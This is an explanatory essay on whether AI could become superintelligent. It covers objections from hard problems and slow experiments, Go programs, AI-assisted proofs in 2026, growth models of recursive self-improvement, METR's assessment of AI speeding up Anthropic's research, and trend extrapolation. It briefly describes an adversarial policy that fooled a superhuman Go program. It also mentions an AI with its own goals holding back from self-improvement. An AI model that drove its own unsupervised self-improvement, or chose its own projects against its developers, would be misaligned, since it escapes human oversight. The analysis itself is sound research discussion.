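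Chollet is right that modern physicists owe most of their abilities to other people. But language models learn much of what other people have worked out by training on a large share of everything published, and AI agents use the same software tools as human workers. They do not learn what people pick up only by doing the work beside someone who knows it. Chollet's argument is stronger against the idea that one machine could outdo a whole civilisation, but neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's requires a machine to do that.

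### Hard problems and slow experiments

Bengio thinks it "far from certain" that people can build AI wildly more intelligent than themselves. He points out that many computing problems run into an exponential wall, where the work needed grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. The best-known examples are the NP-hard problems, such as planning the shortest tour of a list of cities. Computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method can solve every case of such a problem without this rapid growth in work.

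Suppose that a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer that is *k* times as fast can then handle, in the same time, a problem of size

*n* + log₂ *k*

When a method's running time roughly doubles with each added city, someone who can use it to plan a tour of 50 cities could plan a tour of only about 70 on a machine a million times as fast. If scientific progress were mostly like this, a vast lead in computing power would produce only a modest lead in results.

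Much practical work probably avoids the exponential wall, which applies to exact solutions of the worst cases. Most of it needs only a good solution to a typical case. In 2006 mathematicians could find the provably shortest tour through 85,900 points on a microchip because real chip layouts have structure that a clever program can exploit. People face the same wall, so it cannot explain why machines would stop at the human level in particular. Bengio's objection does count against any claim that intelligence has no upper limit.

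Knowledge of the world raises a different difficulty. Kelly mocks what he calls "thinkism", the belief that a sufficiently great mind could cure ageing or settle questions in physics by thinking about them. Somebody also has to grow the cells, treat the patients and wait. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 how much a slow part limits the whole, and his formula fits research as well as computers. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project and a machine does the thinking *s* times as fast, the project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

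1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If thinking takes up 80 per cent of the time in a drug project and a machine does it 10,000 times as fast, the whole project goes only about five times as fast, because the other 20 per cent takes as long as before. A five-year project would take about a year, which would still matter to patients.

Advocates reply that a better scientist also spends less time on experiments, because she picks the informative ones, runs many at once and simulates the rest. The time saved will vary by field. Mathematics and games don't require physical experiments, so if machines can surpass people quickly anywhere, it should be there.

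### Go

The board game Go was the clearest early test of whether machines would stop at the human level. John Robson proved in 1983 that, under the Japanese rules, the time needed to compute perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board, and nobody has worked out perfect play on the standard board. But a program can beat human champions without playing perfectly. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

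That version of AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. The next year DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from the rules alone, by having it play against itself and rewarding the moves that led to wins. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100 games to none. Its improvement did not pause at the human level, and there was no reason to expect a pause there because it had not trained on human games.

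Go programs that surpass people can still be unreliable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. This opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into a kind of encirclement that KataGo misjudged, although ordinary amateurs could beat the opponent. A strong amateur then learned the trick and beat a leading program in 14 games out of 15.

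### The Navier–Stokes equations

AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. In 2026, AI systems began to settle famous questions in mathematics, starting in May with a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

On September 8 OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the speed of a smooth flow can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements about the equations. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI proved statements C and D, in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid. The proof therefore did not settle whether the speed can become infinite when no outside force acts on the fluid.

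The AI agents did most of the mathematics. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first set nearly 100 agents to work on the simpler Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's resistance to flow, and they had a result after about 50 hours. The company then ran roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and had a proof after 88 hours. People chose the problem and started with an easier one. They also had a hint, because OpenAI began after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had resolved a related problem. The two were in fact working on the Euler equations with an outside force.

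Another AI model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called a kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that wrote it. In September International Business Times noted that nobody had independently verified the result. By late November Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* treated the problem as solved, and reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster had just announced a stronger solution. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only one of the seven problems solved. The company that made the claim also supplied the Lean version, so the case for this result is good, but less secure than the case for the Riemann Hypothesis became.

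### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is closely connected with how the prime numbers are spread out. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, every point where the function equals zero has real part ½. On October 6 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that these zeros all lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could occur. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, had not expected to see even the weaker statement proved in his lifetime.

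Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20. It adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a similar problem about polynomials. Stepanov built an auxiliary polynomial that had a zero repeated many times at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated *M* times at each of *N* points, then *N* ≤ *D*/*M*.

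Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but they cannot differentiate a whole number. The substitute for repeated zeros is a long chain of theta lifts, transformations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed using √X steps in the chain for a sum over the primes up to X. In a note on his website, Alpöge says he found the general approach in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the right version of the full problem. He also writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has not yet mastered parts of the argument. The work took about six weeks.

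Nobody else can say exactly how much Alpöge and Claude each contributed. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which had gone public the day before, though he says a cynical reading of the timing is false. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, a blog post that reproduces a news report, quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz comparing the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The comparison seems fair, because Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and few people could have told Claude where to look.

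The proof's validity does not depend on his account. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, and volunteers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the files compile and that the theorem in them is the real Riemann Hypothesis. The second check is needed because a kernel can accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof, so an error now would require several separate programs to have failed in the same place. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein ran his own tests on all 175,187 files and found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed Rubinstein's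 checks the next day.

Human understanding lags well behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation on December 2 that still leaves out the key arithmetic bound. The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand. The Clay Institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

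The proof Alpöge obtained with Claude does not show that the problem was beyond people. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of more than 900 pages that he had written without AI over almost twelve years. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, thinks the proof is credible, but Masullo says it is not fit to submit. If it succeeds, Claude's clearest benefit to Alpöge was saving time.

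### From mathematics to other fields

Finding a proof of limited length is an NP-hard problem, and no computer could have found a 17-million-line proof by trying every possibility. Guided search found one anyway, so the exponential growth in possibilities is a poor reason to expect machines to stop near the human level in mathematics. These results do not answer the objection about slow experiments, because mathematicians do not need experiments.

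Go programs gave almost no evidence about other skills, but Claude gives more because the same family of models also writes software and answers legal questions. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, concludes that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as adding that this includes AI research itself. Yudkowsky also points out that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance, so nobody can say that AI companies searched for a famous problem that happened to be easy for machines. Understanding AI considers the opposite possibility, that AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggles to plan a wedding.

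Yudkowsky's condition is important because results are much easier to check in some fields than in others. A program can check whether a proof is correct within hours, at little cost and without a human judge, and developers can use the result to train the next model. Software tests do much the same, though they miss more errors. Biologists can also test a drug definitively, but that takes years and thousands of patients. There is no comparable test of whether a minister chose the right policy or a judge was wise, and AI still lags in tasks that need judgement. The proofs of 2026 are therefore strong evidence only for fields where results can be checked quickly and reliably.

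## Could AI improve itself into superintelligence

Machines have done best in fields where results can be measured quickly, and AI research is partly such a field. A researcher who changes a training program can often tell within days whether the resulting model scores higher for the same cost. Advocates give AI research special weight because a machine that was good at it could help build its own successor.

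Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, because design is intellectual work. The better machine could do the same, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Later writers call this process recursive self-improvement. A model takes part in it by doing some of the research for the next model, even if human staff do the rest and the model never rewrites its own program.

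Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Suppose the first machine builds one that is 10 per cent better, that machine builds another 5 per cent better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. The machines would improve for ever, but none would be more than 22 per cent better than the first. Good's argument needed a further premise about how large the gains would be and how long each would take, and most of the later dispute is about that premise.

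### The argument as a growth model

Economists often write the missing premise as an equation:

dI/dt = k·Iᵖ

Here I is the machine's capability, dI/dt is the rate at which it grows, and k sets the pace. The exponent p measures how strongly capability affects its own growth rate. If p is 1, a machine that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before, so doublings get longer if p is below 1 and shorter if p is above 1, in which case the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

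Suppose that an AI's capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level raised to the power p, and that it first doubles in 12 months. If p = 2, the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. Capability grows a thousandfold in about 10 years if p = 1, and in about 74 years if p = ½.

| Time | p = 2 | p = 1 | p = ½ |
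|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 18 months | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.63 |
| 24 months | infinite | 4.00 | 3.34 |
| Thousandfold | just under 24 months | 10 years | 74 years |

During the first year the three curves never differ by more than 10 per cent, and nobody can measure machine capability that precisely. After 18 months the curve for p = 2 is well above the others, but those two still differ by only 8 per cent, even though one reaches a thousandfold increase 64 years before the other. A person who watches AI double in capability over a year therefore learns very little about whether an explosion will follow.

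The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Something the equation leaves out would stop the growth first. He also points out that the infinity depends on treating improvement as continuous, whereas AI models come in generations that each take time to build. If every generation takes at least a month, only a finite number can appear before any given date, and each adds a finite gain. Capability can become infinite only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be extremely fast without being infinite. If each generation took six months and squared the capability of the last, a machine that started at 2 would reach 65,536 in two years.

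Bostrom's 2014 book contains the best-known model in which p is 2. He divided the effort that goes into improving a machine, which he called optimisation power, by the machine's recalcitrance, meaning the effort that a given improvement takes:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom supposed that developers working with constant effort had been doubling the capability of their systems every 18 months, roughly in line with past improvements in chips and software. For constant effort to produce this exponential growth, the difficulty of improving the system, which he called recalcitrance, must fall in inverse proportion to its capability. If the system then supplies the effort itself, doubling its capability both doubles the effort and halves the difficulty, so it improves four times as fast.

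Thorstad reports that, under Bostrom's assumptions, capability doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. These figures fit a machine that at first contributes as much to its own improvement as its developers do, and contributes more as its capability rises. The mathematics is sound, so the model's accuracy depends on whether constant effort produced the past doublings.

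### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad shows that this claim is false for computer chips, using figures from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding researchers and money. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen over that period, or about 7 per cent a year. Bostrom's model depends on improvements getting easier, but this decline shows that they were getting harder.

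Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. He argues that replacing the researchers with machines would not help, because the remaining problems are harder. Even a small decline in research productivity would add up over the many generations of machines that an intelligence explosion requires.

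He gives four other reasons for doubt. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, just as slow experiments limit a drug project no matter how fast the researchers think. Physical limits will rule out some ways of improving, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Performance has also risen much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Finally, sustained explosive growth is so unusual that he thinks anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence.

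The argument from performance is the weakest of these. Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in the ratings of chess and Go programs. But those ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. The growth model has the same problem, because p has no definite value until somebody chooses a unit for capability, and Thorstad is right to ask advocates for one.

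His point about sustained growth is much stronger. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve with p above 1 to the growth of the world's population. The curve matched the past well and reached infinity in 2026. But growth began to slow within a decade, and the population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

Chalmers had tried to supply the evidence that Thorstad asks for. He proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, he thought the difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and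 still could not have designed a computer.

### Whether the research pays for itself

Falling research productivity does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because automation would also increase the amount of research. The outcome depends on whether research effort or difficulty grows faster. In chip development, research effort rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistor counts. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as transistor counts, chip progress would have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting harder to find. The number of researchers grew more slowly because a chip with twice as many transistors cannot do twice as much research.

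Software that does research might multiply in this way. Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and other researchers make the argument with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt ∝ Lᵏ·A¹⁻ᵇ, with k written as λ and b as β below

A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much it can do with a given amount of computing, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L stays constant and β is above zero, efficiency grows more slowly than exponentially.

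Ord explains what Davidson and colleagues (2026) add to this. They suppose that AI can do research as well as people can. Labour then depends on how many copies of the AI the available chips can run, and software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many. So L grows in proportion to A, and the two exponents combine:

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if the return to research, λ/β, is above 1, meaning that each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency. Ord adds that the model includes only the number of AI researchers, not their intelligence, so real progress could be faster.

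In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The efficiency estimates they collect range from a 1.5-fold to a threefold improvement each year for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and from 3.5-fold to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. If total research effort triples each year, the whole-process estimates give a return between about 1.1 and 2.1, while the pretraining estimates give 1 or less. In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the return at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Together, these estimates slightly favour acceleration but do not exclude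 the opposite.

A return just above 1 would also produce a fairly gentle explosion. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the return is 1.2 and p is only 1.1. Each doubling then takes 93 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, the curve would reach infinity in about 15 years. If it took a month, the curve would get there in about 15 months. The speed of research when machines take it over therefore matters as much as the return.

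These calculations leave out the computers on which researchers test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work. Suppose research labour rises tenfold while the number of chips for experiments stays the same. If labour can fully replace experiments and the two count equally, research speeds up 5.5-fold. If output depends on the square root of labour times the square root of computing, a common assumption in economics, it speeds up 3.2-fold. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, research does not speed up.

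Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by studying how AI companies responded when the price of computing changed relative to the cost of staff. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They also note that past progress in algorithms depended on growing computing power, which suggests that a shortage of chips would slow further progress. The opposing argument, that better researchers choose better experiments and learn more from small ones, is plausible but has not been firmly quantified either.

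### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, most figures on how much AI speeds up AI research came from companies that sell AI. On November 5, 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic based on 11 weeks of access to internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

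METR's researchers examined benchmark scores, training computation, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main published measurement compares how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

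That figure includes three models that Anthropic had finished between July and October but not released. They raised the estimate from the 1.7 reported in the company's documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with steady progress before and after it. The unreleased models make that reading harder to maintain.

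METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories.

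The lower figure could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. In that case the twofold speed-up would exaggerate how much progress in the world's best AI had accelerated, which is what matters for superintelligence. METR's other explanation is that rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast* describes a separate objection from Ord, who treats Mythos as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run and also arrives at 1.4. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to show.

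METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have played a large part in late 2025, but METR thinks they explain less of the acceleration now. Progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is consistent with METR's estimate. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions only because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude". But staff said that AI still helped mainly as an assistant and seldom did important research alone.

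Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls in October, saying that the newest internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

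Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR itself says is ideal.

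The published scores are good evidence that Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks has accelerated, but weaker evidence that the rate of progress has doubled, because the earlier rate may have been unusually low and the index covers mainly tasks with clear answers. Anthropic has since said that it has crossed its published threshold for dramatic acceleration.

A doubled rate is also different from a rate that keeps rising. If equal steps on the index stand for equal percentage gains in capability, a steeper straight line is only a faster exponential, with p still equal to 1. An explosion would require the line to keep getting steeper. METR thinks this may be happening, but a year of scores is too short to show it, just as the first year in the growth model was too short to tell the three curves apart.

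### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calculates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from the fact that capability depends on both software and training computation. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth in capability. Computation is still growing at its old rate, so software has to supply all the extra progress, and it must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If software normally supplies two-thirds of the growth, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

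Cotra then assumes that labour and experimental computing are equally important, so that the pace of software research depends on the square root of each. If the supply of chips has not grown any faster, a two- to threefold gain in pace takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace rises with time. Cotra estimates that after several months the gain in labour is about tenfold. She compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside, which is worth much more than nine extra colleagues who would have to spend time coordinating.

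Each step is reasonable, but small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. If the true speed-up is 1.4 instead of 2, the same arithmetic gives only about three times as much labour before the adjustment for harder ideas. If labour counts for a third of research output instead of half, the range of four to nine becomes eight to 27. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. She notes that it matches the employees' estimate of 12, though METR's low opinion of those polls makes the match weaker evidence. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, made a more cautious estimate in July from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. According to METR's *Notes*, he concluded that coding agents alone plausibly make each researcher more than twice as productive.

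Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Rodriguez gives an example in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks, so all the steps after the first would fit into one further year. But halving the time for each equal step assumes that p is above 1, which is the point in dispute.

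Cotra's calculation can even be used to argue against the sequence. On her assumptions, AI had to multiply labour roughly tenfold to double the pace once. If chips kept growing at the old rate, doubling it again would require software to improve seven times as fast as it originally did. That would take 49 times the original labour, even if ideas did not become harder to find. AI may manage that, since companies can run many more copies of a better model, but each doubling of the pace requires adding more labour than the one before.

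### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate that it requires each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents came into use.

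Over a ten-point rise, gains of 15 per cent a point would compound to make research four times as productive, while gains of 9 per cent would make it only 2.4 times as productive. The 9 per cent estimate still implies a considerable speed-up, so it is compatible with METR's finding. AI could have doubled the pace at Anthropic while the company still needed more chips and staff to speed up further.

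The 9 per cent figure does not justify much confidence that an explosion will not happen. It rests on the same kind of self-reports that METR distrusts, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Their paper also came out before METR's assessment, which may point to a higher figure. In a research note with the same title, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Revenue could add to the feedback, because a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips, although building data centres takes longer than copying software.

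The technology writer Ramez Naam made an older argument from diminishing returns in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014). He pointed out that Intel already combined thousands of engineers and powerful computers into something more capable than any one person, and used its own chips to design better ones. This feedback loop had run for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Naam thought that the difficulty of designing better minds would likewise grow faster than the minds' abilities. His example shows that feedback alone is not enough to cause an explosion, but Davidson's model depends on a company with human-level AI being able to copy the AI that does its engineering, which Intel could not do with its engineers.

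*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI with goals of its own might hold back from building a more capable successor, because it would have no reliable way to ensure that the successor shared those goals. People face the same problem when they build more capable AI. This gives little reason to doubt self-improvement while human staff direct the research, because they can set a model to work on the next one whatever the model's goals are. It would matter more if the AI chose its own projects.

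An acceleration could also begin and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a program with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half the computation, making one a thousand times as efficient does not quite double the efficiency of the whole. Some parts also have a fixed limit, such as low-level code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity and so can never get more than twice as fast. AI will probably help most with such work at first, because engineers can easily measure the results. Better basic designs for models are harder to test, and progress may slow if AI does not learn to find those too.

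Even a lasting acceleration might not lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that other work requires. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI could become extraordinarily good at writing code, proving theorems and making models more efficient while improving slowly at tasks for which training data are scarce and results are hard to judge. Its skill in AI research would then grow explosively, but it would not yet meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

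## What the trends show and how far they can be extended

Forecasters can extend a trend to predict superintelligence without settling whether AI will improve itself. They fit a curve to the past values of a measurable quantity and extend it into the future. This predicts only future values of that quantity, so they also have to assume that a certain value amounts to human-level AI or to something beyond it.

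The roboticist Hans Moravec made a well-known early extrapolation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He extended the trend in how much computing power a given sum of money buys, which had grown exponentially for decades. To estimate how much would match a person, he calculated how many calculations per second a computer would need to do the retina's work and scaled that up to the whole brain, which gave about ten trillion. He projected that supercomputers would reach that figure around 2010 and personal computers around 2030.

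The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the curve much further in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He traced it back through transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to the tabulating machines of 1900, and argued that a new technology had taken over each time an old one reached its limits. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected what he called the singularity to come when the computing power added in a single year was a billion times that of all human brains combined.

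Supercomputers passed Moravec's ten trillion operations per second in 2002, ahead of his schedule, when no program was anywhere near human-level AI. His curve held up well, but it measured only the computing power available to programmers and could not be used to predict when they would find a program that made good use of that power.

Forecasters now prefer to measure what AI systems can do. Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who lists several such measures, says they have all been growing exponentially, and concludes that extending them "suggests very short timelines". The present argument relies mostly on two of these measures, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

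### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation's researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes over each task in a large collection, most of it software work. They then have an AI agent attempt the tasks and fit a logistic curve to its results. One way to write the curve is

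P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here, t is the time the task takes a person, and s measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so h is its 50 per cent horizon. If s is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of h. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released early in 2026, had horizons of roughly 16 hours at 50 per cent and 4 hours at 80 per cent.

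People often misread these numbers. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish its work in one hour, and it cannot necessarily do everything that a person can do in 12 hours.

To find how fast horizons are growing, divide the time between two models by the number of doublings:

doubling time = months elapsed / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives METR's time horizon estimates as 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By these estimates, the horizon doubled twice in six months, or once every three months. At that pace, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in another 22 months.

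That calculation depends on one very uncertain measurement. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A true value of 5 hours would imply a doubling time of about eight months, and 66 hours would imply about six weeks. METR therefore fits its trend to many models. Its first report, in March 2025, found a doubling every seven months since 2019.

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if they double every seven months.

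According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the update also added tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's original collection, and some that are more open-ended. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

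The test designs had nevertheless improved. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Two ratings a year apart are too few to establish a trend to extend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month figure therefore applies only to work whose results a program can check.

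### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI builds its index with a statistical model that estimates each AI system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the benchmark scores. This puts systems on one scale even if they never took the same test, much as two chess players who have never met can both have ratings. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixed it by assigning scores to two existing systems, including 150 to GPT-5.

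Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

Forecasters can convert one series into the other. Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that, among the models METR had tested, each doubling of the 80 per cent horizon corresponded to a gain of about five points on the index. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would mean the horizon doubled every 4.3 months, and a gain of 16.4 points would mean it doubled every 3.7 months. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied the same method to Anthropic's version of the index and estimated that the most capable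 models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

The close match with METR's 3.6 months provides limited reassurance because the conversion rate came from METR's own results and both series consist largely of self-contained problems with easily marked answers. If models do better on such problems than on other work, both series will overstate the models' abilities.

### Growth that levels off

The formula that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to the world's population in 1960 was

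N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹

where N is in billions and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero, and the population infinity, on a day they gave as Friday, November 13, 2026.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
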